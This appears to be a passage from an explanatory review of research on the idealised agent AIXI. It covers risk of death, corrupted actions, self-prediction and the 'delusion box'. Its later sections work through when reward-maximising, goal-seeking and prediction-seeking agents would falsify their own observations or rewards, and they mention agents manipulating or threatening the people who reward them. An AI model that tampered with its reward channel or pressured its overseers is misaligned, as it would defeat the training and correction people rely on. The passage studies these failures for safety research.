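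In a world with a constant 10% risk of death at each step, only about one agent in 200 survives the first 50 steps. The chance of surviving forever is zero, so no agent reaches the limit in the second theorem. The proof bounds the errors AIXI would make in a safe version of the world, where it always survives. For the risky world, the theorem therefore describes agents that happen to have survived for a long time.

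Such a lucky agent is not necessarily reasoning badly. Martin and colleagues call what happens to it an observation selection effect, since AIXI only sees histories in which it is still alive. Its survival is still evidence that its world is safe, even though it could not have observed anything else. Suppose a million agents start out, half in safe worlds and half in risky ones. After 50 steps, all 500,000 in the safe worlds remain, along with about 2,600 in the risky worlds. If every survivor is 99.5% sure that its world is safe, 99.5% of them are right.

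AIXI's inference from past survival to future safety is sound if safe worlds are as common as its prior implies. But every physical computer can break, so all the surviving machines are in risky worlds and are overconfident about their safety. The fault is in the prior, which gives weight to worlds where the machine is indestructible. Bayes' rule then increases that weight each time the machine survives.

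A more sensible prior would make this overconfidence rare. If the safe world starts with only $2^{-20}$ of the risky world's weight, the agent must survive 132 steps before the safe world catches up. At a 10% risk of death per step, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million.

AIXI's confidence also doesn't extend to actions it never takes. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff, which is certain death. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence against the hypothesis that jumping is fatal, and that hypothesis keeps its weight. In their words, AIXI learns that it "will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". To become sure that it is immortal, it would have to take deadly risks and survive them.

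### The shortfall as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. They know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A program that stops producing output may only have stopped making predictions, just as a tide table can end on 31 December although the tides continue. On this reading, the missing 0.2 in the first example is probability that AIXI has not assigned to anything.

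Imprecise probability theory was designed for this kind of ignorance. The agent works with a whole set of probability measures, called a credal set, instead of a single one. In the example, the set contains every way of dividing the missing 0.2 between white and black, so white has a probability somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The agent then needs a rule for choosing actions when it has only ranges to go on. Wyeth and Hutter study a rule called the Choquet integral, which here equals the expected utility under the worst measure in the set:

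$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\,\in\,\text{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp$$

$\text{Core}(\nu)$ is the credal set, and $u$ is the utility of a whole history, such as the discounted sum of its rewards.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst that can follow a silent program is a reward of 0 forever. The pessimist who doesn't know what comes next and the agent that expects to die then give every policy the same value. They disagree once the designer subtracts 1 from every reward:

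| Possible rewards | Value of staying alive | Value if the percepts end (death) | Value if the predictions end (ignorance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1, agent receives 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0, agent receives −0.5 | −5 | 0 | −10 |

After the subtraction, the worst possible future is a reward of −1 forever, which is worth −10. Staying alive is better than that, so the agent no longer prefers death. The subtraction lowers the worst case along with all the other rewards, but it doesn't change the value of death.

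Expecting the worst can also make an agent reckless. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the percepts first. The reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the percepts means death, always taking action 2 is worth only 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. But no reward in this environment is lower than 1, so an agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance assumes it will get at least 1 at every step, even after the percepts end. For this agent, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, so it chooses action 2. That is a fatal mistake if the percepts end because something has destroyed the agent. The designer could prevent it by making 0 a possible reward.

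Wyeth and Hutter don't think ignorance alone justifies pessimism, and they suggest looking for a well-founded form of normalisation instead. Their paper on embeddedness gives some evidence for this. The variant of AIXI they study there can fail to predict an environment that merely copies its actions, but they show that once its probabilities are normalised, it learns any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary chooses the actions. Normalising makes sense if the missing probability is a gap in the predictions. But it would also remove every prediction that the percepts will stop, which would bring the critics' charge that AIXI considers itself immortal closer to the truth.

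### Does the end of percepts mean the end of the machine?

Without normalisation, AIXI considers futures in which an anvil falls and no further percept arrives. With non-negative rewards, it ranks them as low as any future can be. In a comment on his dialogue, Bensinger objected that a halting program describes a world that ends entirely, rather than one that carries on without AIXI. He is right, but the distinction makes no difference to an agent that only maximises reward, since it gets none in either case. It would matter to an agent that had goals for what happened after its death.

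A more serious difficulty is that Martin and colleagues define death only in terms of percepts, so nothing connects the end of the percepts to AIXI's hardware. If someone switches the computer off for a year and then restarts it with its memory intact, the next percept follows the last one, and by this definition the agent never died.

A program can also stop producing output when nothing has happened to the machine. Round numbers take few bits to describe, so a program that stops after exactly $2^{20}$ cycles can have far more weight than one that stops at some arbitrary cycle nearby. A program that stops when an anvil lands would also get its weight from being short, and Rob's argument about halting programs was that it would not be short enough. The 2016 theorems don't settle whether it would be, because they cover how an agent responds to a given risk of death but not how much risk AIXI's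 prior assigns to an anvil.

Near misses can partly mislead AIXI about danger. A robot that has survived fifty knocks to its casing may have learned that knocks damage its camera and lower its reward. But it has also lost confidence in every program that gave those knocks some chance of ending its percepts, compared with the safe version of the same program. If a program treats an anvil as fatal but not knocks, surviving the knocks leaves its weight relative to its safe version exactly as the prior set it.

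## Can AIXI learn that its own actions come from a machine?

Engineers could give AIXI a more informative near miss than a knock to its casing by briefly and harmlessly making its computer output an action AIXI did not choose. When surgeons stimulate someone's brain, that person can notice the change in their own behavior and conclude that their thinking is physical. If AIXI could draw the same conclusion about itself, it might then work out what an anvil would do to its computer.

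Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, describes a similar case suggested by the mathematician Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site, and in some rooms radiation flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose it gets a reward of 4 for working in the corridor. In a contaminated room, it gets 10 for scrubbing the floor and 0 for dropping the brush, but nine times out of ten the radiation turns "scrub" into "drop". Trying to scrub there therefore gives an average reward of 1, so the robot should stay in the corridor.

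Standard AIXI goes back into the room every time. Its memory records the actions the machine actually output, with a reward of 0 when it dropped the brush and 10 when it scrubbed. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that predict only percepts, so an unexpected action never lowers a program's weight. The programs that predict a reward of 10 for scrubbing and 0 for dropping the brush have made no mistakes. When AIXI plans, it assumes that it will take the best action at every future step, so it expects to scrub this time and values the room at 10.

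A researcher who commented on Bensinger's drafts argued that AIXI would soon adapt to a fault that gave one action the effect of another. That is true if AIXI's memory stores the action it chose, but here the memory stores the action that was carried out, so the argument fails.

### Recomputing past choices

AIXI's definition leaves room for a repair because it doesn't cover every history. It selects the best policy from the start, which determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself. AIXI usually would not have produced a history that contains a corrupted action, so the definition has to be extended to cover such histories. The usual extension is to choose the best action given everything in the record. Wyeth compares this to watching a foolish friend play a video game badly and then taking over the controller. AIXI can learn how the game works from the friend's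 moves, but it learns nothing about itself from them.

Wyeth and Hutter came up with a different extension, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening of electronics. It ignores the recorded actions and works out from the percepts what AIXI would have chosen. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, AIXI's policy $\pi$ gives exactly one action for each history, and the recomputed actions are

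$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\cdots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

The agent first computes what AIXI would do with no history. It pairs that action with the first percept it actually received, computes the second action, and continues up to the present. It then does whatever AIXI would do after this rebuilt history. At step $t$, this takes roughly $t$ times as much computing.

The rebuilt history shows that in the contaminated room the agent repeatedly chose to scrub and got 0. Hardened AIXI learns that choosing to scrub there earns a reward of 10 only one time in ten, so it stays in the corridor.

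Wyeth proved a theorem about this agent. Let $\mu$ be the real environment, and let $f$ describe the corruption by giving the probability of each output for each action the agent might choose. Let $\mu_f$ be an imaginary environment that receives the chosen action, corrupts it according to $f$, and passes the result to $\mu$. Then for every sequence of percepts,

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t}\,e_{1:t})=(\mu_f)^{\pi}(a^*_{1:t}\,e_{1:t})$$

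The left side is the probability of those percepts when hardened AIXI, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, runs on a faulty machine in the real environment, summed over every sequence of actions $a'$ that the machine might have output. The right side is the probability of the same percepts when ordinary AIXI runs on a perfect machine in the imaginary environment. The expected rewards are therefore equal too. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, $\mu_f$ is one of AIXI's hypotheses, so AIXI can learn about the corruption the same way it learns about anything else.

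Wyeth uses the theorem in an argument about anvils, though the theorem itself doesn't cover them. Suppose engineers let AIXI learn about the world and tamper with its computer in small ways before they give it powerful motors. Because the tampering obeys the same physics as everything else, a short program that explains it would probably simulate that physics and let the state of the chip determine which of AIXI's choices take effect. In this program, none of AIXI's choices take effect after an anvil crushes the chip, and the reward may be zero forever.

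This supports the commenter Cyan's view that predicting survival takes the extra bits, because after the surgery a program needs some rule about the chip just to fit the history. But the argument is still informal.

Wyeth thinks hardened AIXI is unlikely to decide that its choices never matter, even though physics always determines what the chip outputs. The chip's output is very hard to predict from physics, whereas the recomputed choices match it perfectly as long as nobody is tampering. The hypothesis that AIXI's choices control the output therefore predicts better in normal conditions.

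Wyeth also admits some limits. A real machine would run only an approximation of AIXI, which would improve with more computing power. The approximation might treat its earlier, worse choices as corrupted and conclude that it should seek more computing power to prevent corruption. Wyeth has not been able to prove whether this would happen. Hardened AIXI also learns about its hardware only through faults, and may be unable to infer that it is part of the world just from seeing that computers exist. Finally, it rebuilds its history from its percepts, so it needs an intact record of them, and the method can fail if radiation alters that record.

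Hardened AIXI can believe that something in the world interferes with its actions, but not that the chip produces its choices.

### Why no hypothesis contains AIXI

AIXI can't have that belief because it is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Logicians rank quantities by how well a computer can approximate them:

| Level | What a computer can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimable | Reach any precision on request | The probabilities in a simple game of chance |
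| Lower semicomputable | Produce estimates that rise towards the true value, without showing how close they are | The environments in AIXI's hypothesis class |
| Limit computable | Produce estimates that eventually settle, but may go up and down first | A version of AIXI that accepts nearly optimal actions |
| Beyond limit computable | Nothing that is sure to settle | Exact AIXI in its original form, with an unlimited lifetime |

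In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) worked out where AIXI belongs in this ranking and found two obstacles to approximating it. If two actions have almost the same estimated value, more computation may never reveal whether they are tied or one is slightly better. With an unlimited lifetime, the original equation also makes rewards conditional on the percepts continuing forever, and this condition is harder to evaluate than the environment itself.

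They remove the first obstacle by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. They remove the second by weighting each reward by the chance that the agent survives to receive it, as in the theorem on death in the previous section. The resulting agent is limit computable, which is still one level harder to compute than the environments in AIXI's hypothesis class.

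Standard AIXI doesn't need a hypothesis about itself, because it plans its actions instead of predicting them. A Bayesian learner's predictions are guaranteed to become accurate if its hypotheses include the process that generates its data, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. An agent that predicts its own actions but lies outside its own hypothesis class doesn't meet this condition, so it lacks the guarantee.

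### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to make AIXI predict its own actions is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history as a single string of alternating actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Its hypotheses assign probabilities to actions as well as percepts, so a hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's action well. For example, if the agent has two equally weighted hypotheses, and one gives the action "scrub" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1, then scrubbing changes their weights to 0.9 and 0.1 before any percept arrives. The agent's action is therefore evidence about which world it lives in, and changes what it expects to perceive next. Choosing actions on this basis is a form of evidential decision theory.

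Joint AIXI, the variant mentioned earlier, can fail to learn an environment that merely copies its actions. If each action is a single bit, a history might begin 11 00 00 11. Standard AIXI learns the copying rule from any sequence of actions, because a short program implements the rule and, by taking the actions as input, gives every correct percept a probability of one.

Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct percept does not converge to one, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct percepts tends to zero. They adapted this result from a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence. The actions have to be incomputable. A copying program in the joint prior has to predict the actions as well as the percepts, and if it treats the actions as coin flips,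 its probability for the history halves with every action. Programs that predict these actions better can then keep their influence, even if they predict the percepts worse.

Normalisation fixes this for deterministic environments that keep producing percepts. Since the normalised probability of the correct bit tends to one, the probability of the wrong bit must become negligible in comparison. Together, the two theorems therefore show that joint AIXI's lasting mistake is to assign some probability to receiving no percept at all. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI keeps assigning some probability to dying in an environment that never ends, whereas standard AIXI assigns a growing probability to its survival.

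Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalisation would be enough in noisy environments, but this is an open question. It is also not known whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a harmful sequence of actions itself. They conclude that these difficulties justify Hutter's decision to treat actions as inputs.

Even with an accurate model of itself, joint AIXI would go back into the contaminated room. It uses its predictions of its actions to weigh hypotheses, but when it plans, it assumes it will take the best action at every future step. It could be 90% sure that it will drop the brush and still value going back in as if it were going to scrub.

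### An agent that doesn't assume it will follow its plan

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent called Self-AIXI that uses predictions of its own behavior when it plans. It has one mixture of hypotheses about the environment, $\xi$, which it updates on percepts, and another about its own policy, $\zeta$, which it updates on actions. It then takes the action

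$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. It optimises only its present action. In the nuclear example, experience teaches Self-AIXI that it drops the brush nine times out of ten in contaminated rooms. It values entering at $0.9\cdot 0+0.1\cdot 10=1$, and stays in the corridor.

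Catt and colleagues wanted a theory of programs such as MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which saves computation by learning to predict the results of its own planning. They weren't trying to solve the problem of corrupted actions. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

They also prove that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI, under two assumptions. The first is that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers, but they didn't construct a set of policies for which this is true. The second is a technical condition they call "sensible off-policy". Wyeth argues that this condition practically assumes the conclusion, and illustrates the problem with an example from a researcher who goes by Diffractor.

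An agent on an island wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water, it could also choose to sink. Staying is worth 5, arriving 10 and drowning 0. If Self-AIXI thinks there is only a 30% chance that it would choose to swim, it values jumping in at 3, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum. AIXI would jump in, because it assumes that it will carry out its plan. But AIXI also goes back into the contaminated room because of that assumption.

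*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) avoids the problem by having the agent pick a random action with a small probability $\tau$ at each step and otherwise act as before. This version eventually comes within a small margin of optimal performance without the questionable assumptions. However, random exploration is dangerous near an anvil. If the agent explores on 1% of its steps and dropping the anvil is one of ten available actions, it will drop the anvil after about 1,000 steps on average.

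Self-AIXI can believe that it won't do what it now intends, and it can learn which percepts precede its mistakes. But it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. It uses its actions to update only its model of its own policy, so they can't be evidence about what the environment contains.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Self-AIXI's first assumption requires a set of policies that includes the policy of an agent reasoning about that same set. Adding the agent's policy to the set may not be enough, because the larger set may change the agent's predictions and therefore its actions. Its new policy may then be missing from the set.

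Reflective oracles break this circle. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it couldn't compute. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than $p$?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. It must answer correctly unless the probability equals $p$, in which case it may answer at random.

The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it has more than an even chance of outputting 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers with a fair coin flip, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano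 proved in 2015 that an oracle can meet these requirements for all programs at once.

Researchers at MIRI then defined reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle. This agent is no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so it can consider environments that contain other agents exactly like itself. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that this makes reflective AIXI easier to approximate than anyone has shown exact AIXI to be.

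In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use these oracles to build a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about that set. Players who start without knowing the game, or even that they have opponents, can learn to respond almost optimally to one another. To ensure enough exploration, each player repeatedly samples a hypothesis according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. The same construction puts Self-AIXI's own policy among the policies Self-AIXI considers. That meets the first assumption in the convergence proof, but the paper doesn't address the "sensible off-policy" condition.

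All the players have to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for independent agents. This requirement is more reasonable for a single agent that models itself. Some programs run forever without producing output, and the oracle divides their missing probability among the possible outputs. Reflective AIXI therefore lacks the shortfall in probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as the chance of death. It would need to represent death explicitly, for example as a black screen that never changes.

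Reflective AIXI can believe that the world contains a machine that computes exactly what it computes. But it still treats its own actions as inputs from outside that world and expects to carry out its plans, so it would go back into the contaminated room.

Wyeth combines these ideas in self-reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle, predicts actions and percepts together, and optimises only its present action. It can learn that radiation changes its behavior without recomputing its past choices. If the machine always swaps two actions, it does worse than hardened AIXI, which learns to choose the opposite of the action it wants. Self-reflective AIXI chooses the action it wants and gets the other one. Wyeth also tried to prove that self-reflective AIXI performs almost optimally if it trusts itself enough, but has since marked the proof as broken because the agent can undervalue actions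 it wouldn't normally take.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans and colleagues develop a similar agent, embedded AIXI, whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. They show that, with a reflective oracle, a universe containing such agents is one of these hypotheses, so the agents can learn to predict themselves and each other. Such an agent can also learn about others from its own choices. For example, in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, its decision to cooperate is evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

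They say that Self-AIXI lacks this ability because its beliefs are separate. Wyeth thinks the separation matters less than that. With a reflective oracle, the joint and separate priors differ by at most a constant factor, so Self-AIXI can learn to make almost the same predictions. Wyeth is right about long-run prediction, but a constant factor could still decide whether the agent drops an anvil on itself, just as the choice of universal machine could.

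As an alternative to the reflective oracle, Meulemans and colleagues also construct an oracle that answers questions only about the agent's own predictive model. This version keeps the missing probability, which they suggest assigning to a special symbol meaning that the universe, including the agent, no longer exists. But they have to limit how often a program can consult the oracle, so the agent can only approximate optimal planning.

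Standard AIXI may avoid an action because it expects the action to cause a disaster. Embedded AIXI may also avoid an action because taking it would be evidence that the agent lives in a bad universe, and if it never takes the action, it never finds out otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any deterministic policy, even one that drops an anvil on the agent's own computer, some prior beliefs make that policy look best to the agent.

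## The delusion box: agents that can rewrite what they observe

Hardened AIXI can cope with a machine that corrupts its actions, as long as its record of percepts is accurate. But an agent that maximises reward may have a reason to corrupt those percepts itself. If it can reach the wire that carries its reward, it can set the reward to the maximum and ignore the task.

Yudkowsky raised this possibility before he wrote about the anvil. A wiki entry by AlexMennen (2013) traces the argument to a January 2005 message on SL4, a mailing list about future technology. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, so its users could not rely on that channel to train it.

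In his 2005 book on AIXI, Hutter wrote that a very intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, and that if there were no such people, AIXI might hack its reward directly. He expected AIXI to resist, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive in the long run, and he compared this to most people's avoidance of hard drugs. But in AIXI's equation, survival matters only as a way to collect more reward. Hutter's argument therefore works only if hacking the reward shortens the time AIXI has to collect it.

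### A box between the world and the agent

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the case where hacking has no such cost. They split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world where the task is, and a delusion box, which sits between that world and the agent. Each action has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$. The inner environment receives $a^e_t$ and returns an observation $o^e_t$. The other part, $d_t$, is a program that the box runs on this observation, so that the agent receives

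$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

The observation here includes the reward. At the start, the program $d$ passes everything through unchanged. At any step, the agent can replace it with another program, such as one that shows a fixed picture or changes only the reward. Nothing in the inner environment can read this program.

The box stands for any method an agent might use to control its own inputs. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The paper puts the delusion box in the same category, in which the agent leaves its reward function alone but feeds it false information.

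The delusion box needs none of the machinery from the last section. The inner environment and the box together form one computable program, which is already among AIXI's hypotheses. AIXI can therefore understand the box, whatever it fails to understand about the anvil.

### Four agents and what they want

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that learn and plan like AIXI but want different things. In place of the reward, each has a utility function $u$, which gives a number to every history, and a horizon function $w$, which sets how much each future step counts. The value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ is

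$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\Big[w(t,|hao|)\,u(hao)+\max_{a'}v_t(hao\,a')\Big]$$

This equation alternates sums and maxima as AIXI's does, but with any prior $\rho$ in place of the universal one. The length $|hao|$ is the number of steps in the history so far.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | The next $m$, equally |
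| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step where the observations satisfy the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | All of them, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | The next $m$, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, so the less probable the history, the better | Only the one $m$ steps ahead |

AIXI is a reward-maximising agent with the universal prior. Ring and Orseau conclude that the first three agents in the table will use the box and that the knowledge-seeker will not. They call these conclusions "statements" and support them with "arguments", because most fall short of theorems and proofs. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, also points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

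### The reward-maximiser

Let $p$ be the probability the agent gives to the existence of a box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if there is a box but it doesn't use it. If the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1, it expects at least $p$ per step, even if it gets nothing when there is no box. If it leaves the box alone, it expects at most $p\bar r+(1-p)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward of 1 whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

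$$p>p\bar r+(1-p)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 per step by honest work will use the box when it is more than 2/3 sure that the box exists. For an agent that earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. The threshold reaches 1 only when honest work earns the maximum reward.

These thresholds are upper limits, because the derivation uses the assumptions least favorable to the box. Suppose instead that honest work earns $\bar r$ whether or not there is a box, and that trying to use a missing box still earns nothing. The agent then compares $p$ with $\bar r$, and the thresholds fall to 0.5 and 0.9. If trying to use a missing box doesn't reduce the agent's reward, any probability above zero that the box exists is enough for the agent to try it.

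The derivation also doesn't explain how $p$ becomes high. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to make it as high as necessary. AIXI explores only when it expects to gain by it, so this needs some support. But the box is cheap to test. Say AIXI has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.5 per step. It can spend one step telling the box to output a reward of 1. If nothing happens, it loses that step's reward and goes back to work. If the box is there, it gets 1 for all 1,000 steps. The test is worthwhile when

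$$1{,}000\,p+499.5\,(1-p)>500$$

which is true for any $p$ above 1 in 1,001. For an agent that earns 0.9 per step, the figure is about 1 in 112. A bad enough prior could still prevent the test, for instance by giving high probability to a world that punishes any use of the box forever. So nobody could prove that AIXI uses the box under every universal prior, but it takes an unlucky prior to stop it.

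Hibbard notes that the argument also applies to agents other than AIXI. It holds for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, and for an agent that relies on the single most probable model of its world instead of a mixture. How well the agent predicts affects how soon it finds the box, but not how much it gains from using it.

The reward-maximiser only has to set its observed reward to 1, so it can leave the camera images unchanged and go on watching the inner world. Its reward is then 1 whatever it does there, so every action $a^e$ is equally good and only the tie-breaking rule decides between them. The agent has no reason to do its task or to obstruct it. That changes if something in the inner world could remove the box or alter the agent, because the agent then has to look after its own survival, as a later section explains.

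### The goal-seeker

A goal-seeking agent gets its utility only once, and each step of delay halves what it is worth. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal has $n$ steps, while reaching the goal in the inner environment takes $l$ steps. Using the box is then worth at least $p\cdot 2^{-n}$, and honest work is worth $2^{-l}$. The agent will use the box once

$$p>2^{\,n-l}$$

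An office robot, for example, might have the goal of seeing a cup of coffee on a desk. One image is enough, so $n=1$. If making the coffee takes ten steps, the robot will use the box as soon as it gives the box a probability above $2^{-9}$, or 1 in 512. If making the coffee takes two steps, the threshold is 1/2. If a full cup is only one step away, the box saves no time, so no probability is high enough for the robot to use it. For most real tasks, $l$ is far larger than ten, so the threshold is close to zero.

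Ring and Orseau assume that honest work is sure to succeed. If the robot has an even chance of spilling the coffee and failing for good, honest work is worth half as much and the threshold falls to 1 in 1,024. Even a patient robot that cared only about seeing the coffee eventually would prefer a box it was sure would work to honest work that might fail.

The robot's history records that it told the box to draw a cup, because the program $d$ is part of its action. But Ring and Orseau define the goal as a function of the observations alone, so this record can't affect whether the robot achieves it. Unlike the reward-maximiser, the robot has to replace its camera image with a false one, so it can no longer see the office.

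### The prediction-seeker

A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation. It can succeed by learning about the world, but also by making its observations easy to predict. Even without a delusion box, facing a blank wall would satisfy its goal.

Ring and Orseau argue by counting prediction errors. If only two observations are possible at each step, every wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight. An environment that starts with weight $2^{-K}$ can survive at most about $K$ such halvings, so the agent makes at most about $K$ errors before it learns to predict that environment. Suppose the true environment takes 10,000 bits to describe, but all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of $2^{-30}$. The agent should then need fewer errors to become confident that there is some box than to learn the details of the world behind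 it, perhaps 30 instead of 10,000. It then programs the box to output a fixed sequence and never makes another error.

This is the loosest of the arguments. The figure of 30 is right only if the group of environments with boxes keeps all its weight, but some of its members also make wrong predictions and drop out. The argument proves only that the agent becomes confident of having a box no later than it identifies its exact environment. Once it has identified a deterministic environment, it can predict everything without the box and gains nothing from using it. The box is most useful to a prediction-seeker when the world is noisy or too complicated to learn within the agent's horizon.

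### Why the knowledge-seeker looks at the world

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make its history as improbable as possible under its original prior. In a deterministic world, this probability, $\rho(h)$, is the total weight of the environments that agree with the history, so the agent lowers it by ruling out as many environments as it can.

Suppose an agent knows it has a box and has four equally likely inner worlds left to rule out, with a combined weight of 1 for simplicity. If one look at the world rules out two of them and a second look rules out one more, the remaining weight falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4, and the agent's utility rises from −1 to −1/4. If the agent programs the box to show a blank screen instead, all four worlds predict a blank screen, so it rules out nothing and its utility stays at −1. In general, the most an agent can learn from false observations is that it has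 a box. Orseau said in his interview with MIRI that an agent can fake rewards but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would write into its own observations.

Ring and Orseau state this result only for an idealised version of the agent, which knows its true environment when it plans but still measures utility by the original prior. They expect the learning version to behave similarly. Even for the idealised version, the result rules out only consistent use of the box, and a learning agent might well try the box to find out what it does. It would also have no reason to avoid a program that swapped black and white, since that destroys no information.

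Orseau (2011) proves in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* that, for a class of horizon functions, the knowledge-seeking agent eventually does as well by its own standard as an agent that knew the environment from the start. AIXI has no such guarantee. The proof doesn't mention delusion boxes, but it supports the expectation that the learning agent will end up behaving like the idealised one.

### When noise counts as knowledge

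Two years later, Orseau conceded in the interview that this agent works only in deterministic environments. In a noisy one, it might watch television static forever. He added that one could fairly call this "self-delusion".

The agent goes wrong by treating an improbable history as knowledge. Suppose a television shows one of about a million ($2^{20}$) equally likely patterns of static at each step. Any pattern makes the history about a million times less probable, whereas opening a door to see whether the lamp behind it is red or green only halves the history's probability. The agent therefore always prefers the television and never opens the door.

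In a sense, the agent is learning which sequence of static it receives, because each new pattern eliminates all the deterministic programs that predicted a different one. But the old patterns don't help it predict the next one, so there is always more to learn.

Hibbard connects this flaw to the delusion box in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), observing that the knowledge-seeker prefers the real world only if the box can't produce random observations. If the agent could attach the box to a source of randomness, it could make its own static instead of watching a television's. Orseau's remark that an agent already knows what it would write into its observations is true if the box runs a fixed program, but the agent couldn't predict random output.

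Researchers now call the 2011 version an entropy-seeking agent because it seeks high-entropy observations, meaning ones that are hard to predict. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that this agent can fail to seek knowledge even in deterministic environments if the percepts may stop. Suppose an action leads to one particular percept with probability one half and otherwise to no percept. The usual entropy formula gives this action $-\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac12$, or half a bit, although the agent may learn nothing from the only percept that can arrive.

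### Measuring what the agent learns

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the definition. Their agent, KL-KSA, gets utility from becoming more certain about which environment it is in. The information gained from a percept $e$ is

$$\text{IG}(e)=\text{Ent}\big(w(\cdot)\big)-\text{Ent}\big(w(\cdot\mid e)\big)$$

where $w$ is the agent's distribution of weight over environments and $\text{Ent}$ is its entropy in bits. The entropy is zero when one environment has all the weight. Before the percept arrives, the gain the agent expects is

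$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\text{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is the agent's overall prediction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}$, which gives the agent its name, measures how much the prediction of each environment $\nu$ differs from $\xi$. If all the environments make the same prediction, every term is zero, even if that prediction is noisy.

For an agent with two equally likely hypotheses, one with a red lamp behind the door and one with a green lamp, the choices look like this:

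| Choice | Entropy of the next observation | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the static | 20 bits | 0 bits |
| Open the door | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Have the box show a blank screen | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The entropy-seeking agent watches the static, while KL-KSA opens the door. If KL-KSA had to consider all computable environments, it would at first expect to learn a little from the television, because some programs predict which pattern comes next. As those predictions fail, the expected gain shrinks and the agent has reason to turn to something else. KL-KSA values static from a randomised delusion box no more than static from a television, so the new definition also deals with Hibbard's exception.

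Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information. They also show that, unlike AIXI, it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, since there is little left to learn in a trap. A prediction-seeking agent might enter one because it could predict everything from then on. The paper reports toy experiments in which KL-KSA behaved as expected.

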